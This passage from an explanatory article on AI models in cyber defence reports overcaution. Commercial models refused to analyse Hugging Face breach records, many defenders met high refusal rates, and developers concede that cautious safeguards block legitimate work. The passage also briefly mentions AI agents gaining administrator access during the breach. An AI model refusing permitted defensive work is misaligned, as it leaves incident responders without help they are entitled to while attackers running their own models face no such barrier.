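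Every model AISI used found something worth fixing. AISI concludes that any recent model is likely to help, so defenders did not have to wait for access to Mythos. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study, carried out with AISI.

### Defenders whom the safeguards block

Safeguards can hinder defenders, because investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. In July, commercial models refused to analyse the records of the breach at Hugging Face, so its staff used an open-weight model instead. Axios reports that many other defenders have also had high refusal rates. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines do not face these refusals.

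The developers do not dispute that their safeguards block legitimate work. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that it had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so the rate for a security team could be much higher.

Their main answer is vetted access. Anthropic's Defense level explicitly covers incident response, and Daybreak is OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic aims to decide on a Defense application in two days, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. A company that applies after an intrusion starts may be too late, so it needs approval in advance. Even with approval, Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work.

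An open-weight model on the company's own machines is a sensible backup. The company can use it without anyone's approval, and breach records, which may contain live passwords, stay in-house.
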